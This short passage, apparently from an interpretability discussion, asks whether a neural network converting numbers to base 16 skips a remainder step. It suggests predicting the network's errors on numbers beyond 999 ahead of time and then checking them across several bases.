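| It cannot tell 4,095 from 4,096 | 0 or 1, then 0, 0, 0 | 1, 7, 7, 0 |

A network could realistically leave out the remainder step, because for numbers up to 999 the quotient at position 2 in base 16 is never more than 3, and skipping the remainder there would cause no mistakes. Researchers should write down the mistakes they predict before they run the network on larger numbers. If the network then made those mistakes across several bases, that would support the account much more strongly than a single correct answer for 4,096.
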